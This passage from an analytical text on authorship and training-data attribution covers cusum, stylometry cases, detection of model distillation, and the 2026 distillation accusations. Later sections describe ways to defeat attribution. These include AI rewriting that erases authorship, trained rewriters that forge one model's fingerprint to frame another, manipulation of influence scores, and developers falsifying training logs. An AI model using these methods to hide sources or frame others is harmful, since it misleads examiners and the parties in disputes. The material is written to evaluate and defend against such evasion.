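The history of the cusum technique in Britain and Ireland shows what can happen when courts accept a method before anyone has tested it properly. Its inventor was A. Q. Morton, whose earlier computer analysis had divided Paul's letters among six authors. Cusum, short for "cumulative sum", was supposed to reveal where a second person had inserted words into a text. For each sentence i, the analyst measures a feature xᵢ, such as the number of words, and subtracts the text's average x̄. The value plotted at sentence k is the running total:

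Sₖ = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (xₖ − x̄)

The analyst plots a second line in the same way for another feature, usually the number of two- and three-letter words. Morton theorized that the two lines would stay together while the words were one person's, and that a gap between them would show where somebody else's words began.

Defence lawyers used cusum from 1991 to argue that police officers had added incriminating sentences to confessions. It persuaded the Court of Appeal in London that Tommy McCrossen's conviction was wrongful. But between 1992 and 1994, at least five published studies found serious flaws in the technique. According to Grant, researchers easily produced cases in which it attributed text to the wrong person or missed a change of author. The two lines on a cusum chart also count different things, so the analyst must choose a scale for each, which can widen or narrow the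 gap between them. When researchers used statistical tests instead of judging the charts by eye, they found no significant effect.

British police sometimes added words to confessions in this period. In 1987 a court acquitted Paul Dandy after a test for faint impressions on paper showed that someone had added a one-line admission to his statement. A method that found insertions in almost any text would therefore have been right in some cases, and each success would have made it look more reliable. Only tests on texts known to have a single author could show how often it gave false alarms.

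The damage extended to methods other than cusum. In 1998 the Crown Prosecution Service told prosecutors in England and Wales not to use any linguistic evidence of authorship and to attack it vigorously if the defence did. It narrowed this guidance to cusum only in 2005, when it was preparing a terrorism prosecution.

### J.K. Rowling as Robert Galbraith

In July 2013 a tweet claimed that Robert Galbraith, the author of the crime novel *The Cuckoo's Calling*, was really J.K. Rowling. The *Sunday Times* asked Patrick Juola to check. Juola compared the book with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and with crime novels by three other British women, Ruth Rendell, P.D. James and Val McDermid. He ran four tests, on word lengths, sequences of four characters, pairs of words and the 100 most frequent words. He ruled out any author who did not come first or second in every test, which left only Rowling.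 She later admitted that she had written the book.

Juola's design had two strengths. Others already suspected Rowling, so he did not have to search thousands of novelists for the best match. And because *The Casual Vacancy* is not a crime novel, a shared genre could have made the other candidates look like a closer match, but not Rowling.

The rule was lenient, though, because with four authors and two passing places in each test, an author who had not written the book would pass half the time on average. If the tests were independent, such an author would pass all four with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Even if the true author always passed, the likelihood ratio would be only 16. Ainsworth and Juola treat the tests as independent, but the tests overlap, so the ratio was probably lower. And if a fifth novelist had written the book, one of the four authors might still have passed all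 four tests.

The stylometry therefore gave moderate support to a tip that was already specific. The newspaper had also noticed that Galbraith and Rowling shared an agent and a publisher. Rowling's admission settled who wrote the book, but it doesn't establish the method's error rate. Estimating how often similar analyses are wrong would require collecting the failures too, and those get much less publicity.

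### The search for Bitcoin's creator

Someone published the design for Bitcoin in 2008 under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, and no admission has settled who it was. In April 2026 the *New York Times* named Adam Back, a British cryptographer whose earlier work the design cites. Back denied it, and the stylometrist who had compared the writings called the results inconclusive. The case that Back is Nakamoto therefore has to rest on other evidence, although the inconclusive result doesn't rule him out.

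Searches of this kind can easily produce an impressive match with the wrong person. In an invented example, an anonymous writer has ten unusual habits, such as a rare spelling or two spaces after a full stop. Each habit occurs independently in 5% of writers. An investigator finds a suspect who shares three of them and calculates the chance of this match as 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

That would be correct if the investigator had named those three habits and that suspect in advance. But any three of the ten would count, and an innocent writer has about a 1.2% chance of sharing at least three. If the investigator checks 100 innocent candidates, there is a 69% chance that at least one will share three or more. An analyst who chooses the features after seeing both texts can also keep the similarities and leave out the differences, which is one reason Cheng wants a standard set of features. In *United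 States v. Trenkler*, a bombing case that Cheng mentions, prosecutors stressed the parts that two bombs had in common, and a dissenting judge asked why several significant differences should count for less.

A shared milieu makes the problem worse. The people who might have invented Bitcoin include cryptographers who read the same papers, argued on the same mailing lists and picked up each other's terms. Suppose that each of the ten habits occurs in 30% of people in such a circle instead of 5%:

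| | Writers in general | Members of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Share three habits named in advance | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 37 |
| Share at least three of the ten | 1.2% | 62% |

Most innocent members of the circle would then match. The habits may still be good evidence that the writer belonged to it.

Malcolm Coulthard used authorship evidence properly in the 1998 appeal of Derek Bentley, whose confession had helped to convict him of murder. The confession often had "I then" where most people would say "then I". Coulthard compared it with 1.5 million words of ordinary spoken English and with the language of police statements, and found that "I then" was typical of the police. The phrase couldn't identify a particular officer, but it was evidence against the officers' sworn claim that the statement was in Bentley's own words.

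### What the analyst should not know

An analyst who knows what answer the client expects may find it without intending to mislead, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. Ainsworth and Juola describe an experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had earlier declared a match. The researchers said that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original answer.

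The second experiment used more ordinary information. Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. For half of the pairs, the researchers told them either that the suspect had confessed or that the suspect had been in jail at the time of the crime. Four of the six examiners contradicted at least some of their earlier decisions. Both experiments had very small samples and concerned fingerprints, but an analyst who chooses which features of a text to count has at least as much room for bias as someone comparing two prints.

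Looking back, Grant thinks he compromised one of his own analyses before it began. In August 2004 a police officer phoned to tell him that investigators were holding a high-value terrorist and would have to release the man in forty hours unless they could prove that he had written a certain document. Grant passed the details on to two colleagues who would help with the analysis. The suspect, Dhiren Barot, may well have written the document, but no statistic calculated afterwards could measure how far the call had influenced the analysts' choices.

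This is why Grant wants forensic linguists to validate the whole protocol for a type of case. A program may have a known error rate on a standard collection of texts, but someone still has to decide which comparison texts to give it, which passages to leave out and when to stop. Testing the program alone would miss any errors those decisions can introduce. Grant compares the problem to working out the weather on a day before records began. Nobody can check the answer directly, so they can only test the procedure on days when the weather is known, and those days must resemble the one in question.

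### A blind line-up for a chatbot's paragraph

The same precautions would work for tracing a model's output. In the invented dispute over the flood paragraph, Dana Holt's lawyers might hand an examiner the paragraph and Holt's article and ask for similarities. The examiner would certainly find some, since both describe the same flood. A blind line-up would be a fairer test:

1. An organiser who takes no part in the analysis collects 19 other articles about the same flood, preferably including some by other *Courier* reporters.
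2. The organiser removes all names and datelines, shuffles the 20 articles and keeps the key.
3. The examiner writes down the method, its settings and the score that will count as a match before seeing any of the texts.
4. The examiner scores all 20 articles and reports every result.
5. The organiser mixes in similar line-ups with known answers, including some in which the true source is missing.

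The line-ups that omit the source test whether the examiner can tell that none of the articles is the right one. The results on the known line-ups give an error rate for the entire procedure, including the examiner's choices.

Suppose Holt's article ranks first. If it had no closer connection to the paragraph than the other 19 did, its chance of ranking first would be about 1 in 20, and the size of its lead would not change that figure. An examiner could report this figure along with the error rate from the known line-ups. If the method compares wording, the result would support the claim that the paragraph resembles Holt's article more than it resembles other coverage of the flood. It would not show that the developer took the text from the *Courier* instead of one of the forty reposts, or that the paragraph would have been different without the article.

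## Whether style shows what a model was trained on

A match in style can be evidence that a particular model made an output, that one model learned from another model's outputs, or that a model learned from a particular person's work. The evidence gets weaker in that order, because a picture usually has only one generator but a model can pick up a style in many ways.

### Naming the generator of a picture

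Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a small neural network to identify a picture's generator from the picture alone. The network cuts the picture into 64-by-64-pixel squares, scores every candidate generator on each square, and picks the generator with the highest average score.

On the DRAGON collection, the method named the right one of 25 generators for 98.9% of test pictures. Guessing would be right 4% of the time, and the best earlier method, which also needs the prompt, was right for 62.0%. Every generator in DRAGON was given the same captions, so the method could not identify the generator from a picture's subject matter. Accuracy was 95.0% on OpenFake, which has pictures from 27 open and commercial generators. Prompts, settings and picture sizes vary in OpenFake, so some of that accuracy may come from those differences rather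 than from the generators themselves.

The network responds to faint local patterns in the pixels rather than to style as an art critic would recognise it. The generating process leaves these patterns much as a camera's sensor leaves its own noise in a photograph. Identifying the generator correctly therefore reveals little about which pictures it was trained on. Someone could fine-tune a generator on one illustrator's drawings and completely change the look of its output, and the network might still attribute the images to the original generator.

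Text and code carry similar traces. Mikros cites a classifier that Bisztray and colleagues trained on AI-written programs, which told apart closely related models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with more than 97% accuracy. He also cites a study of machine-written text in 18 languages, in which attribution methods worked less well when applied to a different language family or script.

### Why a closed list makes it easier

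These figures come from closed-set tests, in which the true generator is always on the list. A network that always picks a generator from the list, and is 95% accurate on pictures from listed generators, would be right for only 47.5% of the pictures an examiner receives if half of them came from unlisted generators.

Any real list of candidate generators will be incomplete, because model-sharing sites host hundreds of thousands of versions. Livne and colleagues therefore trained the network on 17 of the OpenFake generators and tested it on all 27, using its confidence to reject pictures from the other ten. A stricter cut-off rejects more pictures from unknown generators, but also more from known ones. The network accepted and correctly named 87.5% of the pictures from known generators, averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. That average includes rates far too high to be acceptable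 in a serious dispute.

Most errors on the full lists were confusions between members of the same model family. In the test with unknown generators, the network did worst on fine-tuned versions of known generators, which it assigned with high confidence to a related known generator. An examiner may therefore be able to identify the family of generators a picture came from, but not the specific generator.

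### Traces of a teacher in a student's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the responses of another, the teacher. The training raises the probability of every token in those responses, so the student picks up the teacher's habits of phrasing along with its answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these habits can differ between models on a simple arithmetic problem. Llama 3.3 works under numbered "Step" headings, Qwen-3-8B keeps starting sentences with "Let me", and GPT-OSS-120B uses clipped phrases such as "Thus answer".

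Their method, SCOUT, needs only text from the student and the possible teachers:

1. Give the student and every candidate teacher the same prompts, up to 200 in the team's tests.
2. Replace each word of the responses with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and count all sequences of three, four and five tags.
3. Average each candidate's counts into a profile, and drop the 15% of patterns whose rates differ least between candidates.
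4. Measure the distance between the student's responses and each profile.
5. Correct each distance for how close the other candidates come to the same profile.

The correction resembles the scaling in Burrows's Delta. For a student S and a candidate T, the score is

Z(S, T) = (average distance from S to T − average distance from the other candidates to T) / σ(T)

where σ(T) measures how much the other candidates' distances to T vary. The lowest score wins. Here is an invented case:

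| Candidate | Student's distance | Other candidates' average distance | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.04 | −0.5 |
| Teacher B | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.05 | −2.0 |

The student is closer to A than to B, but so are the other models. Its closeness to B is much more unusual, so SCOUT picks B. If the lead over the runner-up is too small, the method can leave the source unidentified.

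Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that various groups had developed from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Given ten candidate teachers, SCOUT identified R1 for all 12 models with each of four sets of prompts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 12 came from the same two students of R1, and a method biased towards R1 would also have scored 12 out of 12. The only check on such a bias was that SCOUT did not identify R1 as the teacher of the two original models from before the distillation.

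The result also depends on the share of patterns dropped in the third step. For one set of conversation prompts, the score was 5 out of 12 with 5% dropped, 12 with 15%, and 1 with 25%. For mathematics prompts, this share made no difference.

A more demanding test used small student models whose teachers the team had chosen, with four candidate teachers for each student. SCOUT identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the team removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT correctly reported no match in every case. With only 19 students, however, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 15% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a match would have a likelihood ratio of only about 5 or 6.

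The cut-off for naming a teacher is also more reliable when it is set using other students of the same teacher. In the mathematics test, 74 of 76 decisions to accept or decline were right when the team had such examples, and 58 were right when it had none from the teacher in question.

### Related models and later training

SCOUT is much less accurate when the candidates include other models that learned from the same teacher. Jang and colleagues used it to identify the teacher of seven models that had learned from R1. With the original ten candidates, it correctly identified R1 for all seven. When they added six other models that had also learned from R1, it identified R1 for only one.

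DistillDetect, an older method, still chose R1 for six of the seven. It compares the student with an earlier version of itself and measures which candidate's responses became more probable, so habits the student already had matter less. But it needs a copy of the student from before distillation, which an outsider may not have. It also failed on most of the 12 public models when the prompts were conversational.

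Some kinds of further training can replace a teacher's trace. The trace usually stayed readable after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and after training on people's preferences between answers, but not after training on a second teacher's responses. In 36 trials, the team trained students on a second round of 800 responses from a new teacher. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 trials after 5% of the round, in 33 after 15%, and in all 36 after 25%.

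In a separate set of 18 trials, the team removed the new teacher from the list at the end of the second round, which left three candidates. SCOUT still identified the original teacher only six times, exactly as often as expected from guessing. Failing to find a teacher's trace is therefore poor evidence that a developer never used that teacher.

A positive result can also be incomplete. The language model Dream-7B was trained on responses from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its style moved towards both, so a method that identifies only one teacher can miss another. A positive result also doesn't show whether the developer queried the teacher directly or used responses that someone else had published.

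### The distillation accusations of 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed government accusation in a cybersecurity advisory published on September 8, 2026. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object that the six companies used proxies and shared subscriptions to get around the American companies' terms and regional restrictions.

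China replied in general terms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026) and said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a normal technical and commercial issue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Two days after the advisory, Stan (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026) noted that neither the ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, the companies had addressed the specific claims.

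The advisory's details are mostly about access. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it lists the American models they allegedly used, rough dates, and the skills they wanted, but it doesn't compare any outputs. It says that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the 12 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after R1's release early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the period is wrong.

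Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. SCSP, an American policy organisation, adds Anthropic's later figure of 28.8 million for Alibaba in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October. SCSP describes all these numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

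Even accurate counts would not show what the companies did with the responses. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, and those responses may not have been used to train any model. Volume is also a poor measure of influence. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, well under 1% of its total for the four companies, but in experiments by Jang and colleagues, 800 responses were enough to change a small model's apparent teacher.

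Developers' own documents can show more directly what a model was trained on. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. If a team writes that it trained a model on Claude's answers, that is better evidence about that model than any comparison of style, though it doesn't establish how another company trained a different model.

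A stylistic test could supplement the access records because it examines the model itself and is unlikely to share their errors. But it would probably support only a broad claim, such as that Kimi K3 learned from some Claude model. The agencies make a narrower claim, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and they list five other Claude models among Moonshot's sources. Jang and colleagues warn that successive releases may be too similar to tell apart. The student models in their controlled tests were also far smaller than the models in dispute, and each had learned from a single known teacher.

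### How well language models imitate writers

A human author's style often leaves only a weak trace in a model's output. Mikros reports that GPT-4o's imitations of a literary author resembled each other but could still be distinguished from the author's real work. Studies he cites found that models also struggled to reproduce the subtler habits of ordinary writers from limited prompts, and that AI text tends to have more standardised grammar than human writing. The difference may be shrinking, since the newer model o1 was closer to human writing than GPT-4o in a Japanese comparison.

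These studies measure the quality of imitation, which is a different matter from training. Suppose that an authorship verification test compares a chatbot's paragraph with Dana Holt's articles and concludes that Holt did not write it. That is correct, but the chatbot may still have trained on everything Holt published. If the test had found a match, there would be several explanations that do not involve Holt's articles being in the training set:

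| Route to the style | How it could happen | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Imitators | Younger reporters copied Holt, and the developer collected their work | Compare the paragraph with their articles too |
| Descriptions | Reviews mention Holt's short openings and dry jokes, and the user asked for Holt's style | Repeat the request without Holt's name |
| Shared genre | Many local reporters write about floods in this way | Use their flood reports as the comparison texts |
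| Examples in the prompt | The user pasted in two of Holt's articles | Read the whole prompt and repeat the request without them |

The last explanation is the easiest to rule out if someone kept the full prompt, including any web pages the chatbot had looked up. It is also realistic. Mikros cites evidence from Miralles-González and colleagues that even a small sample of an author's writing can steer a model towards that author's style.

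Imitators are harder to rule out. If the paragraph is closer to Holt's articles than to those of any known imitator, the case that the model was trained on Holt's articles is stronger, but the developer may have collected articles by an imitator unknown to the examiner.

### Auditing an image model for an artist's work

An illustrator who suspects that an image generator was trained on their work could commission a similar test. The auditor would train a classifier to tell the illustrator's pictures from those of similar artists, then have the generator draw a range of subjects and count how many results the classifier assigns to the illustrator. Half of the prompts could include the illustrator's name. If the classifier assigns more of those pictures to the illustrator, the generator has learned to connect the name with the style. It could have learned this from the illustrator's own captioned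 pictures or from fan art labelled "in the style of" the illustrator.

The auditor would also have to make sure that the classifier responds to drawing style. Livne and colleagues show how much a network can learn from pixels that viewers never notice. If all of the illustrator's pictures came from one scanner or website, the classifier might instead learn the marks left by the scanner or the site's file compression. Resizing and compressing every picture the same way would reduce this risk.

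The classifier's accuracy on real drawings is not the audit's error rate. What matters is how often the audit would accuse a generator that had never trained on the illustrator's work, and this depends on who else draws that way. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit comes out positive for 90% of generators that trained on the illustrator's pictures:

| What the other generators trained on | Positive audits among them | Likelihood ratio of a positive audit |
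|---|---|---|
| Neither the illustrator nor any imitators | 2% | 45 |
| Many imitators but not the illustrator | 60% | 1.5 |

A positive audit would be fairly strong evidence that a model was trained on an illustrator's work if the illustrator had no imitators, but almost worthless if the illustrator were famous and had thousands, because the model could have learned the style from them. The artists whose style a generator reproduces best may therefore be the least able to use that resemblance to prove it was trained on their work.

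Measuring these rates requires generators with known training sets, some including the artist's works and some not. Dai and Gifford's ensembles, which can drop all of one artist's works, would allow this on a small scale. If most pictures changed as little as the one matched to Thomas Jones when an artist's works were dropped, an audit would give much the same result with or without them.

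## Deliberate evasion and false attribution

Researchers measure most error rates on texts, pictures and models whose makers were not trying to mislead anyone. In a real dispute, somebody often gains from a wrong answer. The developer in the flood case might want to hide a true source, so that no test points to Dana Holt's article. Someone else might want a test to point to a false source, for example by making an unrelated paragraph look like Holt's work. Hiding a true source is usually easier, because any result except the right one is enough, while false attribution requires the test to pick one particular source.

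### Writers who disguise their style

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, asked 45 people who knew nothing about stylometry to hide their own writing style and to imitate another writer's. Each person supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal writing. They then described their neighbourhood in about 500 words while trying to hide their style. They also read an extract from *The Road* and narrated their day in the style of its author, Cormac McCarthy. The task took about an hour on average.

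The team tried three attribution methods, which at best were over 95% accurate on ordinary writing. On the disguised descriptions, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing for two of the methods, and only the one that used 557 features of each text did better. Most people had disguised their writing by using shorter sentences and simpler words. Up to 67% of the McCarthy imitations were attributed to McCarthy, depending on the method. The method with 557 features generally made this mistake about half as often as the others.

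These results exaggerate the effect of disguise. The 95% came from writing in which an author's favourite subjects could help identify them, while the disguised texts were all on one set topic. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) repeated the test with new volunteers and added a control group, who described their neighbourhood without trying to hide their style. With ten candidates, accuracy was about 40% for the control group and about 20% for people who hid their style or imitated McCarthy, compared with 10% for guessing. Disguise therefore halved the accuracy, but much of the original drop probably came from the change of topic. The groups were small, with 17 to 27 writers each.

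Writers who disguise their style can also unintentionally cause someone else to be blamed. A closed-set method attributes 60 of every 100 texts to the wrong person at 40% accuracy, and 80 at 20%. Brennan and colleagues noticed that some writers were repeatedly blamed for other people's disguised texts.

Analysts can sometimes detect that a text has been disguised. Brennan and colleagues describe an earlier study of the *Federalist Papers* that shifted the attribution of essays from Madison to Hamilton with only 14 changes per 1,000 words, although it changed the word counts and not the text. According to *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022), a technique called unmasking still detected the manipulation. Unmasking repeatedly removes the features that best separate two texts and measures how fast a classifier's accuracy falls. If the texts have different authors, accuracy falls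 slowly, presumably because the authors also differ in many less obvious ways.

### Rewriting by language models

Software can now disguise a writer's style. In 2012, translating a text into another language and back gave little protection and often garbled the meaning. The later replication used a newer translation system, which hid style about as well as imitating McCarthy did and rarely changed the meaning drastically. But it sometimes kept a writer's spelling mistakes, which could identify the writer.

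Language models remove far more evidence of authorship. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) found that heavy rewriting by an AI assistant lowered the accuracy of LUAR, a neural network that identifies authors, by 66.5 percentage points on blogs and 52.5 points on company emails. Even when told to preserve the author's voice, the assistant removed most of the evidence that LUAR relies on, while a conventional grammar checker lowered LUAR's accuracy by only 15 points. A method based on surface features of style started with almost the same accuracy as LUAR but lost much less, so a method's accuracy on unaltered text is a poor guide to how well it handles rewriting. Heavy rewriting did little to hide authors who wrote about distinctive topics.

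Many people use an assistant to polish their emails without trying to hide anything, so signs of AI rewriting are weak evidence of deception. Successfully rewriting one text also does not guarantee anonymity, because an investigator may be able to combine all the texts from one account. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) presents a protection designed for that situation.

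Making text appear to come from a particular person has been harder, even for people with a strong motive. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit. Forensic linguists could still distinguish his writing from hers because she used semicolons in a different grammatical role.

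Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o attempt the same kind of impersonation. It received samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and rewrote someone else's text to match. Six verification methods, including LambdaG and a version of the impostors method, then compared the results with the person's real writing. The imitations did not get past them. Some methods rejected the imitations even more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied and less predictable.

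*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) found that newer models did little better. The study gave samples of product reviews by 100 people with consistent styles to six models available in January 2026. Most of the models failed to imitate the reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves, and an examiner could look for that kind of copying.

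Both studies used simple prompts, on the assumption that most wrongdoers would make little effort. Gupta and Ishihara also cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues, in which more strategic attacks hid an author's identity up to 92% of the time and impersonated an author up to 78% of the time. Those are maximum rates, but they show that the failure of simple prompts does not rule out a forgery by someone with more skill or time.

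### Forging the style of another model

A model's style is easier to forge than a person's, perhaps because anyone can collect thousands of samples of it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, had versions of Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents. Classifiers identified the right model for 85.9% of the summaries. The team then trained a small language model to rewrite each summary to pass as the work of another chosen model. They needed their own collection of text from all four models, but had no access to the classifiers they were trying to fool.

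| Rewriting method | Classifier no longer picks the true model | Classifier picks the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 75.2% | 33.1% |
| New method | 85.7% | 60.8% |

The two methods seem to hide the true model about equally well but to differ greatly in how well they frame another. If the new method had only scattered its summaries among the three wrong models, the model chosen for framing would have received about 29% of them. Success also depended on the target model and the material summarized. Claude was the hardest to frame, with success rates from 5% for summaries of scientific papers to 70% for news.

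The forgeries succeeded without distorting the content much more than other rewriting did. On an automatic measure of agreement with the source document, the new method scored 0.659 and the best earlier method 0.667. On a second measure, of whether the document supported the summary's claims, the scores were 0.623 and 0.645. Both compare the rewritten summary with the document, not with the original summary, so they don't directly measure how much meaning the rewriting lost.

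The possibility of forgery weakens the evidence even if a particular text is genuine. Suppose that a classifier picks model A for 85.9% of A's own texts, and that its errors are spread evenly, so that it also picks A for 4.7% of texts by the other three models. If nobody forges anything, a result of "model A" has a likelihood ratio of 0.859/0.047, or about 18. If someone rewrites another model's text to look like A's, the classifier picks A 60.8% of the time. The ratio therefore depends on how common such forgeries are:

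| Share of the other models' texts that are forgeries of A | Likelihood ratio of the result "model A" |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| All | 1.4 |

The classifier can't provide the figure in the first column, so an examiner would have to estimate it from circumstances such as who had the text before the test and who would benefit from the result.

Adding more candidate models to a classifier gives some protection, but it may not last. When Yuan and colleagues added an open model, Gemma, to the candidates, the success rate for forged news summaries fell from about 70% to 41%. They then trained their rewriter further on Gemma's summaries, and the classifier attributed the rewritten versions to a chosen commercial model 68.3% of the time.

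### Manipulating influence scores

Influence scores are also open to manipulation by developers, data sellers and partners in a joint project. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies a dishonest developer. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies people who provide training data and are paid according to its apparent influence. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies several organisations that train a model together, each keeping its data private and sending only its proposed changes to the model's parameters to a central server.

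| Study | What the cheat controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | The training run, but not the data or the influence formula | Moved a chosen training image to first place in 64–88% of attempts, with at most 3 percentage points of accuracy lost |
| Wang and colleagues | Their own data | Raised their payment by at least 200% with one attack and by 185–643% with another |
| Gao and colleagues | Their own share of the joint training | Moved from last of ten participants to between second and seventh |

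The dishonest developer in the first study can manipulate the scores without falsifying them. Many models give nearly the same answers but depend on different training examples, so the developer can train one that gives high influence scores to the examples it prefers, then apply the influence formula correctly. Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor who can submit test questions could catch a developer that invented the scores, but detecting the altered training would require access to the training process or its logs. One adjustment changed the scores without changing any of the model's predictions, so testing the model's answers would not have revealed it. The team also proved that, for some training examples, no model of the type they studied would rank the example near the top by influence.

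In Gao and colleagues' May 2026 study of joint training, the cheating participant added a small amount of synthetic data to its own. Across nine combinations of datasets and models, the joint model's accuracy was between 4 percentage points lower and 7 points higher than without the cheating, so a drop in quality would rarely have revealed the cheating. A common defence that discards unusual contributions caught the cheating participant in at most 2% of training rounds, whereas picking a participant at random would have caught it in 10%.

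Some of the extra credit in that study may have been deserved. The scoring rule rewards any contribution that improves the joint model, and the synthetic data covered categories that were scarce or missing in the participant's real data. But the score was a misleading measure of how much the participant's real data had helped.

These experiments used small models, mostly for classifying images, so the percentages may not apply to large language models. Yadav and colleagues used particularly simple models. They also measured how often manipulation could promote a source, not how often it could hide one. But a developer that can choose which documents rank highest could push Holt's article off the list by filling the top ten with other people's documents.

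### Error rates when someone is cheating

An error rate measured without deliberate evasion does not apply when someone is trying to defeat the test. Suppose a test normally catches 90% of true sources and wrongly flags 1% of other documents. If it does not flag Holt's article, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, so the odds that the article was a source fall by a factor of about ten. If the developer can reduce the share of true sources caught to 20%, the ratio becomes 0.80/0.99, or about 0.8, and the negative result barely lowers those odds.

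A source's traces can also disappear without any intent to deceive, for example when later training replaces the style a model learned from an earlier teacher model. Failing to find a source is therefore not good evidence that the developer never used it, unless the test has been shown to find sources of that kind under similar conditions.

A positive result is more credible if nobody had both a reason and an opportunity to falsify the attribution. A developer accused of copying Holt's article would be unlikely to forge evidence against itself. But Holt might exaggerate the article's influence if payment depended on it, and a company might disguise one model's output as a competitor's.

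Laboratories could measure a more relevant error rate by asking a separate team to defeat the test on documents with known origins. The team should know how the test works, since an opponent in a dispute may know too. The measured rate would apply only to opponents whose skill, resources and access are similar to the team's.

### When the developer supplies the evidence

The hardest case for an examiner is one in which the developer supplies the model, the training data and the training log. An attribution method can then work perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Suppose that the developer in Holt's case is dishonest:

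| What the developer falsifies | Result | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The training set, by leaving out Holt's article | The article can't appear in any ranking | Look for long exact passages in the public model's output, or test it for a random mark that Holt placed before publication |
| The model, by handing over a different one | The scores are correct for a model the public never used | Compare its answers with saved answers from the public service |
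| The training run, by favouring other documents | Holt's article ranks low | Examine the training code and repeat parts of the run |
| The log, by editing it after the complaint | The article seems to have played no part | Compare the log with a copy that an outside body has held since before the dispute |

The last check need not reveal any secrets. Before releasing a model, the developer could give an outside body a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An examiner could later recalculate the codes to confirm that the training set, the log and the model had not changed. This would detect later edits, but not files the developer had falsified before calculating the codes.

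Repeating parts of the training can reveal earlier falsification. Suppose the developer saved the model 1,000 times during training. An examiner could start from one saved version, train it on the documents listed in the log, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the stretches between saved versions, repeating 29 stretches at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one false one. If only the stretch containing Holt's article were false, the examiner would have to repeat half of the training for a 50% chance of including it. The mismatch from one missing article might also be too small to distinguish from rounding differences between computers.

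Yadav and colleagues suggest two other safeguards. One is for the developer to prove cryptographically that it trained the model honestly, which it can do without revealing the training data. This could tie the model to a particular training set, but it would not show where the developer got each document. The other is to check that the model is at a minimum of its loss, as the influence formula assumes. This check is less useful for large neural networks, because even honest training seldom reaches a minimum.

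Evidence from outside the developer's control avoids some of these problems. A data supplier may have kept a copy of what it delivered, and the *Eastmere Courier*'s server log may show that the developer's crawler downloaded Holt's article. A download does not prove that the developer trained on the article, because developers discard much of what they collect. But if the article is missing from the training set the developer hands over, the examiner can ask for the record of when and why the developer removed it.

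## Tracing a harmful behaviour to its training data

When a chatbot tends to give dangerous medical advice, however users word their questions, its developer wants to know why and which training data to change so that it stops. This is a broader question than Dana Holt's, which is about the source of one paragraph. Such a tendency rarely comes from a single document, so safety auditors look for a group of training examples. Attribution decay is less of an obstacle here, because removing a group can change a model even when removing any one member would not.

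### An audit step by step

A full audit has six steps:

1. Define the behaviour with a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers.
2. Choose the quantity to explain. Influence methods need a number that has a gradient, such as the average log-probability of sample answers that show the behaviour.
3. Rank the training examples by their estimated effect on that quantity.
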